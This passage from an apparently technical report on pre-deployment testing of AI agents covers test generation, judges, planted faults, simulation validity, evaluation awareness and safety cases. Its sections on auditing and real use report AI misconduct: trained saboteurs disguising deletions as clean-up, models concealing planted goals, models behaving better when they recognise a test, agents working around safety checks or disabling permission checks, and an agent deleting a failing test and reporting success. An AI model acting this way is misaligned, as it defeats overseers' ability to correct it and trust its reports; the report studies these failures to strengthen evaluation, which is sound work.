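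3. A selector picks the rule whose wording is least like those it has already used. It combines this rule with one of 91 instructions for changing a test, such as leaving out a required detail.
4. A model writes a test for the pair, or reports that the instruction doesn't apply to the rule. In one test, the customer proposes moving two flights to economy but then approves the change for only the first. The agent should refuse.
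5. The agent takes the test, a judge returns pass, fail or inconclusive, and the selector updates its estimates before the next round.

For an online shop's agent, 126 rules and 91 instructions gave 11,466 pairs, of which a run could try at most 400. The selector gives each instruction the score

(chance that it applies) × (expected reward from the verdict) × 0.5^(number of earlier uses)

It sets both estimates at the optimistic end of the range that the results so far support, so it also selects instructions that have had few trials. The last factor keeps it from using the same instruction repeatedly.

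A passed test gets the highest reward and a failed one gets none, which is the reverse of what falsification would use. Lin and colleagues chose this because a failed test can also mean that the test is wrong or that the judge made a mistake. They assume that the agent usually follows its rules, so a pass suggests that the test is valid. The loop therefore looks for valid tests of many different rules and finds failures while doing so.

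The loop generated 1,176 tests across four agents. When Lin and colleagues ran them again, 15 valid tests failed, and a human expert confirmed that the agent was at fault in 12 of them. Ten of those 12 tests combined a rule with an instruction. Adaptive selection mainly saved effort. For the airline agent, it took 52 attempts to produce 50 tests, while random pairs took about 75. Both methods found about the same number of failures.

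The tests can't go far beyond what the agent mentioned in the exploratory conversations. If the maintenance agent never says that old backups need approval before deletion, the loop has no such rule to start from. If the agent consistently states a wrong rule, the loop will treat the wrong behaviour as correct.

### When the failure is a matter of meaning

A program can check whether the maintenance agent destroyed data, but it can't as easily check whether the ticket authorised the deletion. "Clean up the old orders" might mean moving them to an archive or deleting them, and there is no simple way to measure how close the agent came to misunderstanding the request.

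The usual substitute is a judge model's score. Gupta and colleagues have a judge rate each transcript from 1 to 10 and count 7 or more as showing the behaviour. On 40 transcripts that they also rated by hand, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs. Agreement was strongest for very low and very high scores. That is good enough for counting clear cases, but an optimiser depends on the middle of the scale, where a 5 must be closer to failure than a 4. Scenarios with middling scores also varied the most when Gupta and colleagues repeated them, so a small improvement may be due to chance. Averaging over several requests, as Rahn and colleagues do, reduces this noise but requires more runs.

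Optimisation also tends to find cases that the judge rates wrongly. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) edits questions over several rounds to make a model's unsupported claims more severe, as rated by a judge. The ratings rose, and more than half of the increase came from the later rounds. But the same judge could guide the edits and rate the results, so some of the increase may reflect that judge's biases.

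When failures are rare, even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than real failures. If one run in 10,000 is a real failure, and a judge gives a high score to every real failure but also to one harmless run in 100, then the high scores contain about 100 false alarms for each real failure. The company can use the judge's scores to guide the search, but confirm each result by comparing the databases and have a person decide whether the ticket authorised the deletion.

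The stress tests of language-model planners use the planner's uncertainty as one of their signals. This signal doesn't require a judge, but it misses mistakes the planner makes confidently. For example, the agent that mistook `customers_archive` for leftover test data may have been quite sure it was right.

### What an empty search shows

Suppose the testers believe, before they search, that the agent has a 30% chance of containing a serious failure mode, meaning a particular way of failing that the company would want to fix before release. Their search finds such a failure mode 60% of the time when one exists. Among 100 agents like this one, 30 have a failure mode, and the search finds 18 of them and misses 12. It also finds nothing in the 70 sound agents. Of the 82 empty searches, 12 are wrong, so an empty search leaves a probability of about 15%. In general,

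P(failure mode | empty search) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + 1 − π]

where π is the probability before the search and d is the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Left from 30% | Left from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 7% |
| 60% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 4% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

If the probability that an agent has a serious failure mode starts at 30%, a search that finds nothing lowers it below 1% only if the search had about a 98% chance of detecting such a failure mode if one existed. The starting probability matters as much as the search. It is partly a judgement, though a company could base it on how many earlier versions of its agent turned out to have a serious failure mode.

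A second search helps only if it can find what the first one missed. Two independent searches that each detect 60% of failure modes would together miss 16%, and two empty results would leave about 6%. But if both searches detect the same 60%, the second adds nothing. Repeating a search with the same auditor, instructions and judge is probably closer to this case.

### Measuring detection with planted failures

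The formula requires a detection rate, which testers can measure by planting failures. One team gives an agent a known fault, and another team or an automated searcher tries to find it without being told what it is.

Lin and colleagues made eight faulty copies of each of two agents, one for an airline and one for a shop, by rewriting one passage of the agent's policy in each copy. Their tests detected all eight faults in the airline agent and four of the eight in the shop agent. An earlier method, with fewer than a third as many tests, detected five of the airline agent's faults and two of the shop agent's. All the methods they compared missed the same four faults in the shop agent, including one in how it checked a customer's identity. The tests for every method were based on the same exploratory conversations, which may be one reason they missed the same faults.

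In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic. In one training example, the model deleted a project's test data and described this as a clean-up. Using the results of a Petri audit of about 2,100 transcripts, a researcher correctly distinguished the three saboteurs from two harmless models within two hours. The automated report identified only one saboteur. The audit had elicited sabotage from the other two, and the scores of individual transcripts usually showed it, but the averages and overall summary did not. For a failure that matters even if it happens once, testers should read the worst transcripts and give the average little weight.

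In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the largest set of planted behaviours. Each of their 56 models has one of 14 behaviours, such as secretly favouring one country's interests, and was also trained not to admit to it. An investigating agent examined each model 16 times and submitted ten guesses each time, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, in which another model wrote varied texts for the target to continue. Access to summaries of Petri transcripts lowered the rate to 30.9%, partly because the agent followed up Petri's findings instead of exploring for itself.

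An earlier project from 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, reports that a single investigator agent found one model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and that combining many investigators raised this to 42%. A separate agent that held many conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though people had to review the transcripts.

Failures are easier to detect when the search targets a specific behaviour. Gupta and colleagues specified which behaviour the tool Bloom should test, and it distinguished 9 of 10 deliberately altered models from the originals. In the tenth case, the original promoted itself about as much as the altered version. Detection also depended on which model conducted the conversations. With GPT-5, Bloom could barely detect a model that grew more and more cheerful, but with other models it detected the same behaviour easily.

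| Search | Planted failures found | Left from 30% after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, airline | 8 of 8 | 0% |
| Lin and colleagues, shop | 4 of 8 | 18% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, automated report | 1 of 3 | 22% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, with a researcher | 3 of 3 | 0% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, conversation only | 35.5% of attempts | 22% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% of attempts | 15% |

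The zeros come from small samples. A search that detects only 37% of failures would still find three out of three 5% of the time, and if it found nothing, there would be a 21% chance that an undetected failure exists. For eight out of eight, the corresponding detection rate is 69%, and the chance of an undetected failure is 12%. To show a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, testers would have to plant 29 failures and find all of them.

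### Planted and real failures

Planted failures may be easier to find than real ones for several reasons. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of it, whereas a real problem may be more diffuse. The saboteurs in the study by Treutlein and colleagues made no special effort to hide, and some of their sabotage extended to coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see it. People also plant failures they can imagine, and those who design the search probably imagine similar ones.

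Frequency also matters, because the makers of a planted failure want it to appear often so they can be sure it exists. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them, requiring the planted behaviour to appear in more than half of the responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than in an unaltered model. Only seven passed. Searches of the other six could understate the detection rate, because there was less to find. But a failure that passes such a check is far more frequent than the failure that concerns the maintenance company, which occurs in one in 1,000 runs.

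In other respects, planted failures can be harder to find. The AuditBench models had learned to conceal their behaviour, which an agent that simply misreads a list of tables does not do. Detection also depends on how the model was trained. Averaged over the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator succeeded in 51% of attempts when models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22% when models had learned from examples and received the stronger training. A detection rate is therefore specific to both the search method and the kind of failure.

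The company can plant failures that resemble the ones it fears. A separate team can do this without retraining the model, by altering the agent's instructions, tools or notes. Suppose the team plants 20 faults. Ten take effect immediately, such as an instruction to treat every table with "old" in its name as disposable. The other ten begin with a false note early in the run and lead to a deletion more than 100 calls later. The search finds nine of the first ten but only three of the second ten, or 60% overall.

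With so few faults, the 95% interval for that overall rate runs from about 36% to 81%, so a search that finds nothing could lower an initial 30% probability of a fault to anywhere from 8% to 22%. The overall rate also combines two kinds of fault that the search detects at different rates. Finding nothing lowers the 30% to about 4% if the testers were concerned about deletions that act immediately, but only to about 23% if they were concerned about mistakes that start early and take effect late.

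## Checking that test runs resemble deployment

The maintenance company's coverage figures, failure rates and searches come from runs on simulated databases, with simulated colleagues answering the agent's questions. These results apply to real tickets only if the agent would fail about as often on the company's own systems. It might fail more or less often there if the simulation differs from those systems in an important way, or if the agent recognises a test and acts differently. Testers can also misjudge what happened in a run.

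### How driving engineers check a simulator

*Simulation-based Methods for the Validation of Highly Automated Driving* (Jesenski, 2026) gives the usual reasons for testing in simulation: runs are fast, safe, controllable and repeatable. A driving simulator combines a model of the car with a model of the traffic around it, and engineers need to check each separately. For the car, engineers can drive a scenario on a test track, rebuild it in the simulator and compare the positions, speeds and verdicts. For the traffic, they can compare simulated distances and speeds with recordings from real roads. Jesenski notes that earlier traffic models concentrated on simple layouts such as straight motorways, and extends them to junctions.

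Small simulator errors can change a test's verdict. In the hazardous cut-in from the first section, the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s and the other car at 23.53 m/s, so the gap closes by 6.47 m every second. Suppose the simulated brakes take hold when the gap is 5 m, a time to collision of 0.77 s. On the track, the real brakes respond 0.3 s later, when the gap has shrunk to 3.1 m and the time to collision to 0.47 s. If the minimum allowed time to collision is 0.5 s, the ego vehicle passes the test in the simulator but fails it on the track.

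Engineers can correct the simulated delay once they find it, but track tests are slow, so they can't run many. Even if the car passes 30 scenarios on the track that it also passed in simulation, by the rule of three about one in ten simulated passes could still be wrong. Feng and colleagues avoided part of the problem by putting a real car on a track among virtual traffic, so they only had to validate the simulated traffic.

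### Replaying real work

The equivalent check for an agent is to run the same agent on the same work in both environments and compare how often it fails. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did something close to this for chat at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They cut conversations off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After each release, the same grader counted these misbehaviours in real conversations.

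Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned how often it used the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own past conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so a difference in the rates pointed to the test environment. That difference accounted for most of the largest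 errors. Without it, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

The maintenance company can copy this check if an earlier version of the agent is already in use. It would rerun that version in the simulated environment on tickets the version has already handled, then compare the rate of some fairly common event, such as a reversible deletion, with the rate in the logs. Irreversible deletions would be too rare to compare.

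An outside tester without such logs has to use public data. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The loss of accuracy is surprisingly small for such old conversations, but Williams and colleagues did not test a public substitute for private records of agents' work.

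### Simulated tools, users and websites

A chat reply depends mostly on the conversation so far, but an agent's next action also depends on files, databases and services that may have changed since the original session. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, in which a language model simulated the tools. They gave the model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their responses, and read-only access to network services.

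Another model then saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is about chance.

This is encouraging, but a continuation can look real and still contain an error that changes the failure rate, such as listing a table that the agent has already deleted. The aids also help less when the new agent takes a different path from the old one, and new kinds of failure may well occur there.

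The company can check its simulated databases more directly by replaying logged commands and comparing the responses with the real ones. The responses need to match very closely. If 99% match and the mismatches occur independently, a run of 200 calls has an 87% chance of containing at least one wrong response.

Simulated people are harder to check, because there is no single correct reply to compare theirs with. In τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark for customer service agents, a language model plays the customer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read the logs and found that the simulated customers made mistakes. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the benchmark to understate by nearly 50% how reliably the best agents succeed five times out of five. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 classes a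 test of running influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated rather than human.

The company could collect a few hundred questions that its agent has asked real developers, along with their answers, and have the simulated developer answer the same questions. The two sets of answers should contain similar shares of wrong, vague and missing replies. If the simulated developer always answers promptly and correctly, the tests leave out a condition that the company listed among its ten parameters.

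A saved copy of a website can be easier for an agent to use than the live site. Kirgis and colleagues list pop-ups and checks that visitors are human among the obstacles for web agents, and a copy may contain neither. Testers could run harmless reading tasks on both the copy and the live site and compare success rates. This comparison covers only the tasks that matter least, because testers can't safely make purchases or deletions on the live site.

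### When the agent recognises a test

Engineers who compare a car on the track with the same car in a simulator can usually assume that its software isn't trying to work out which one it is in. With a language model, they can't assume this. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests were to GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
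|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies a finished run as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that its alignment is under test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| The model reasons about how it is overseen or graded | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The first row measures how well the model can recognise a test when asked, so it doesn't show that the model noticed during the run. The clues were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Replayed conversations contain few such clues because they were originally real.

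Anthropic also uses the model's internal states to check whether it treats audits as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method used for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading those states examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema mainly objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much these choices changed or in which direction.

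Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned much more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and that tests could largely be told apart from real use by its internal states, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to near the level of American models within a few months.

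#### Whether behaviour changes

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* recounts how researchers suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises studies with conflicting results. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another, doing so had at most a small effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models.

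peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives a striking example from a task that offered the agent an illegitimate shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line changed the share only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment, so peralice calls the result tentative.

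An agent that recognises a test can also perform worse in it than it would in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect one lowered the rate. For example, a maintenance agent that takes a permission error for a test of persistence might keep trying, though it would stop and ask in ordinary work.

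The bias can therefore go either way, but if the result is clean, the company should worry about the agent behaving better when it recognises a test. In the worst case, it never fails in the runs it recognises, so only the others count as evidence. If the agent recognises 40% of 30,000 clean runs, the company has 18,000 useful ones, and its bound weakens from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6,000. If it recognises 99%, 300 runs remain and the bound is 1 in 100. The company probably also loses more of the runs that could end in a deletion, because a ticket with a vague request, a live database and no backup looks more contrived than a routine library upgrade and is more likely to make the agent suspect a test.

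#### Replies to the problem

Replaying real tasks is the most developed way to make test runs resemble deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publication, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh such a result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

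Replayed tasks come from work people gave to an earlier agent, so they may be too short for a new one. In July 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents. It concluded that tests should match real runs in mix and length, and it built new tests from the failures it had observed. Models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in real use, which is good evidence that the tests were relevant, though such tests start from failures that have already happened.

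Monitoring real use avoids the need for a simulation. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's external use that involves tools. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found rare cases in which the model worked around a safety check, sometimes overstating what the user had authorised, and very rare cases in which it launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these were less than 0.01% of monitored completions. The percentage of runs affected can be higher, because one run can include many completions. If each of the maintenance agent's 200 calls per run were one completion and each case fell in a different run, a rate of 0.01% of completions would mean 2% of runs.

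Real use also puts real data at risk. The company could first give the agent only databases with continuous backups, where the failure it fears would usually show up as a near miss. The results would bound the rate of unauthorised deletions in that setting. To apply that bound to databases without backups, the company would have to assume that the agent behaves the same way when it sees that no backup exists.

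### Judges that miss failures

A person or an automated judge has to decide whether each run failed, both in simulators and in real use. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Singapore and six other countries tested two agents on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two judge models scored the runs, and human annotators reviewed the verdicts. The judges disagreed with the annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases, respectively. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the annotators, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies.

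A disagreement rate combines missed failures with false alarms, so it isn't enough to correct a failure rate. The agents passed about 40% of the tests in English, so suppose that 60 of 100 runs are unsafe and that a judge disagrees with people on 23. If all 23 are unsafe runs that the judge passed, it catches 37 of the 60 failures, or 62%, but if all 23 are safe runs that it failed, it catches all 60. The judges' leniency suggests that the first case is closer to the truth.

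The share of real failures that a judge catches, s, goes directly into the number of runs needed. If the agent fails with probability p, a run produces a failure that the testers notice with probability p × s. The rule of three becomes

n ≈ 3 / (p × s)

To show a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, a company needs 30,000 runs with no detected failures if its judge catches every real failure. If the judge catches only 80% of them, the company needs 30,000 / 0.8 = 37,500 such runs. If it stopped at 30,000, it can only show a rate of at most 1 in 8,000.

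The testers also have to measure s. Checking a random sample of passed runs by hand would hardly help, because real failures are so rare that the sample would probably contain none. Instead, they can plant failures, as they did to test their searches. If the judge catches 16 of 20 planted failures, the estimate of s is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%. If s were 56%, the company would need about 53,000 clean runs.

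The formula assumes that planted and real failures are equally easy to notice. If the judge never notices clean-up jobs scheduled for midnight, s is zero for the deletions those jobs make, and more runs won't reveal them. If a program compares the databases before and after each run, the judge's errors matter mainly when it decides whether the ticket authorised a deletion.

### What the logs have to show

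Faults in the tests can also distort results. In the joint exercise's cybersecurity tests, two agents ran into bugs in their virtual machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Such faults usually make an agent look less capable than it is, but in a safety test they can make it look safer than it is. An agent that loses its database connection at call 10 can't delete anything after that. If this happened in a tenth of the company's 30,000 clean runs, only 27,000 should count.

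Pass-or-fail results can't distinguish a careful agent from a disconnected one. Kirgis and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators need to systematically analyse logs of what the agent received, what it did at each step, and what it submitted. They recommend first deciding what the analysis is for, such as finding database deletions by a coding agent. Because such events are rare, people can check every alarm by hand, so the search should miss as few deletions as possible, even if it raises more false alarms.

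The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for this. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analysed 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. In one of these, an agent updating a set of tests deleted one that it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete.

A log must also contain enough information to reconstruct a decision. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions may come from the benchmark, the surrounding software and the model's provider, so it is hard to establish exactly what the agent saw. They also want the log to include the judge's input, criteria and verdict.

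The company could give 20 logs to someone who took no part in the tests and ask what the agent had read before each deletion and whether it had authorisation. If a log omits the configuration file or the agent's notes, that person can't answer, and the company shouldn't count the run as clean. A stricter check is to restore the files and databases to their state just before a deletion, correct the false note about `customers_archive` and let the agent continue several times. If it stops deleting the table, the note was probably the cause. This requires a saved copy of the files and databases, not just a transcript.

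### When old evidence stops applying

peralice's result shows how quickly evidence can expire. An earlier post had reported that models often keep taking shortcuts even when a test is obvious. Four days later, Fable 5.2 behaved differently. A company that had tested Fable 5.1 and found almost no effect from telling it about the test could not have carried that finding over to the next version.

Scores for the same model can also stop being comparable. OpenAI warns that results in its older system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because policies, graders and test sets have changed. It later updated some of its alignment tests and published Astra's results on the new versions. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents in cybersecurity tests that companies had disclosed over the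 summer.

The way people use a model also changes in the time between releases. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. They suggest basing forecasts on the most recent conversations.

For the maintenance company, the evidence to renew depends on what changed:

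| Change | Evidence that can stay | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Ticket frequencies, list of scenarios, comparison of simulated and real databases | Failure-rate runs, searches, planted faults, measurements of test recognition |
| New instructions for the agent | The same | The same, perhaps with fewer runs if a separate program limits deletions |
| Update to an existing tool | Runs that could not have used the tool | Comparison of the simulated and real tool, tests of the surrounding software, runs that could use the tool |
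| More tickets of a type already tested | Results for each type | Nothing at first, but the testers must reweight the results and check that the rarer types had enough runs |
| New type of ticket | Results for the old types, if the agent itself is unchanged | Coverage, failure-rate runs and searches for the new type |
| New judge model | Saved logs | Scoring of the logs and the test with planted failures |

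Adding a tool should be treated like giving the agent new instructions. The agent reads a description of every tool at the start of a run, so a new tool can alter its behaviour even in runs where the tool is never called. A company that rents its model should also lock the model version in its contract or settings, or the provider may replace the model without the company noticing.

Rerunning a small standard set of tests after every change takes few runs but detects only large differences. If the agent completes the 112 tests of the 3-way array once each without a failure, the company can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 37 for that mix of tests. The cautious Bayesian method described earlier requires only about 200 further runs without a failure if the company is 99% confident that an update has not made the agent worse, but that much confidence would be hard to defend after the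 model version changes.

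## Assembling the sufficiency argument and judging it

The company's testers now have coverage figures, failure bounds, a search that found nothing and a comparison of simulated and real databases. To decide whether to release the agent, someone has to connect these results to a claim, work out how much each supports it and record what could still be wrong. Automated-driving engineers do this in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

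### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case usually consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence is a result or record that others can check, and an argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. The company's main claim might be that, over the next six months, this version of the agent will irreversibly delete data without authorisation in at most 1 of 1,000 runs. A smaller claim is that no such deletion occurred in 30,000 simulated runs, and the saved database states are evidence for it. In its argument, the company has to explain why those runs are informative about real tickets next spring.

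In the Assurance 2.0 method, the people writing the argument also list defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim or argument could be wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example that evaluators under pressure may bias the tasks. The writers must answer each defeater with evidence, or assess the remaining risk and have someone accept it. The company can answer the concern that the agent might schedule a deletion for midnight, because its testers watch the databases for a day. It can't fully answer the concern that the agent recognises tests, so it has to allow for this in its numbers.

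### How driving engineers combine evidence

The driving standard ISO 21448 separates known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. As Betschinske and colleagues describe it, engineers first list the hazards, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and look for conditions that could trigger each hazard. They change the design where necessary, then test the known scenarios. They must also show that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and the standard recommends doing this by exploring real traffic and testing fleets over long periods. After release, monitoring shows whether the risk estimate was right.

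For the maintenance agent, a live database without a backup is a known hazardous scenario. A false note about `customers_archive` was an unknown one until somebody thought of it, and the testers should assume there are other unknown scenarios.

ISO 34502 provides a framework for evaluating driving systems by scenario, and its companion ISO 34505 covers how to evaluate scenarios and derive test cases from them. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) write in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* that ISO 34502 emphasises categories based on function, such as perception, planning and control. The corresponding failures for an agent might be misreading a tool's output, misunderstanding the ticket or issuing a command with unintended effects. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues also say that combining the scenario metrics needs further research, so engineers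 have no agreed formula for turning them into a verdict.

The United Nations' assessment method for automated driving uses five kinds of evidence, called pillars. Op den Camp and de Gelder list them as simulation, track tests, drives on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer's procedures and tools, and monitoring after release. For the maintenance company, the first three could be runs on simulated databases, runs on a full copy of its systems and a pilot on databases with continuous backups. An audit would examine, among other things, who can change the tests.

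Op den Camp and de Gelder also distinguish requirements by how a manufacturer can show that it meets them. A table of passed and failed tests provides much of the evidence for meeting a minimum following distance. A rule against foreseeable and preventable collisions also requires an argument about which collisions those are. Avoiding the agent's failure event is closer to the second kind of requirement, because nobody has a full list of the ways the agent could delete data.

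### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible and monitor their vehicles in use. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human.

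UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month later, but one of the two texts, draft UN Regulation 185, is still open to objections and can't take effect before late January 2027. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the relevant agreement six months to object, and the draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. The other text is a global technical regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States. Each country decides through its own procedures whether to put it into national law. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thinks the United States will almost certainly not do so.

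Neither text specifies how much testing is enough. Sidley describes the safety case as the centre of the draft global regulation, which contains no quantitative performance requirements. A session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) says both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The authorities therefore have to judge each manufacturer's argument, and the rules contain no threshold that could be borrowed for agents.

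### The total-risk sum

A failure bound applies only to the kind of use from which the testers drew their runs. For the rest, the cautious assumption is that every run fails. If u is the untested share of use, b the failure bound for the tested share and w the worst-case failure rate in the untested share, then

total risk ≤ (1 − u) × b + u × w

Suppose the testers have bounded the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 for 99.9% of the agent's use. The other 0.1% consists of tickets that change records at an outside payment firm, whose systems they couldn't simulate. With w = 1, the total is

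0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900. The company misses its limit of 1 in 1,000, and the payment tickets account for about nine tenths of the total. The table shows what various changes would achieve.

| Change | Risk from tested use | Risk from untested use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 900 |
| Ten times as many clean runs | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 990 |
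| Half of the untested use tested to the same bound | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| A person must approve irreversible actions and stops 90% of the bad ones | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| A program stops 99% of the bad ones | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| The agent has no access to the payment firm | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |

At $2 each, ten times as many runs would cost about $540,000 extra and still leave the company over its limit. Removing the agent's access means people have to handle about 16 tickets a year. The rows for approval and for the program include the benefit of each measure only in untested use, because the measures may already have been in place during the test runs.

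Approval depends on the reviewer's attention. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) lists automation bias (trusting a machine too readily), alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by the model's output among the ways human oversight can fail. A reviewer who stops only half of the bad actions brings the total to about 1 in 1,700, no better than testing half of the untested use. If only migrations need approval, the reviewer sees about three requests a week and can read each one properly, which would be much harder with seventy a day.

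*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes human oversight and least privilege among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. It is the stronger measure in the sum, because withholding a permission limits the agent even when nobody is paying attention.

The untested share is an estimate. When testers write tickets for a list of known types, it includes the types missing from the list, which the Good–Turing estimate put at about 0.4% of the company's future tickets, possibly 0.75%. Tests on tickets drawn at random from all real work don't need an addition for missing types as long as the mix of work stays the same, because the draw can include rare types. But the company has only 3,000 real tickets, too few to support a bound below 1 in 1,000.

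### The argument for the maintenance agent

Before arguing that its tests are sufficient, the company removes the agent's access to the payment firm. It also installs a short program that blocks every deletion unless a current backup exists, and ends the run at the first blocked attempt. An irreversible deletion can now happen only if the agent attempts one and the program fails to block it, so the testers count attempts.

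| Part of the argument | Evidence | Figure used | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely attempts an unauthorised deletion on known ticket types | No attempt in 30,000 runs on tickets a language model wrote for the 60 known types | At most 1 in 4,800 | Written tickets may be clearer than real ones |
| Few tickets are of unknown types | 12 types seen once among 3,000 past tickets | At most 0.75%, with an attempt assumed in every run | The work may change after release |
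| The program stops attempted deletions | It blocked 300 different attempts, and engineers inspected its code | Fails at most 1 time in 100 | The agent may use a command nobody tried |
| Simulated databases behave like the real ones | Replayed commands and a pilot | None | Small differences may matter late in a run |

The first figure starts from 30,000 runs and makes two deductions discussed earlier. If the judge catches 80% of failures and the agent recognises 40% of runs as tests, about 14,400 runs count as evidence, which gives 1 in 4,800. Without the blocking program, the total would be

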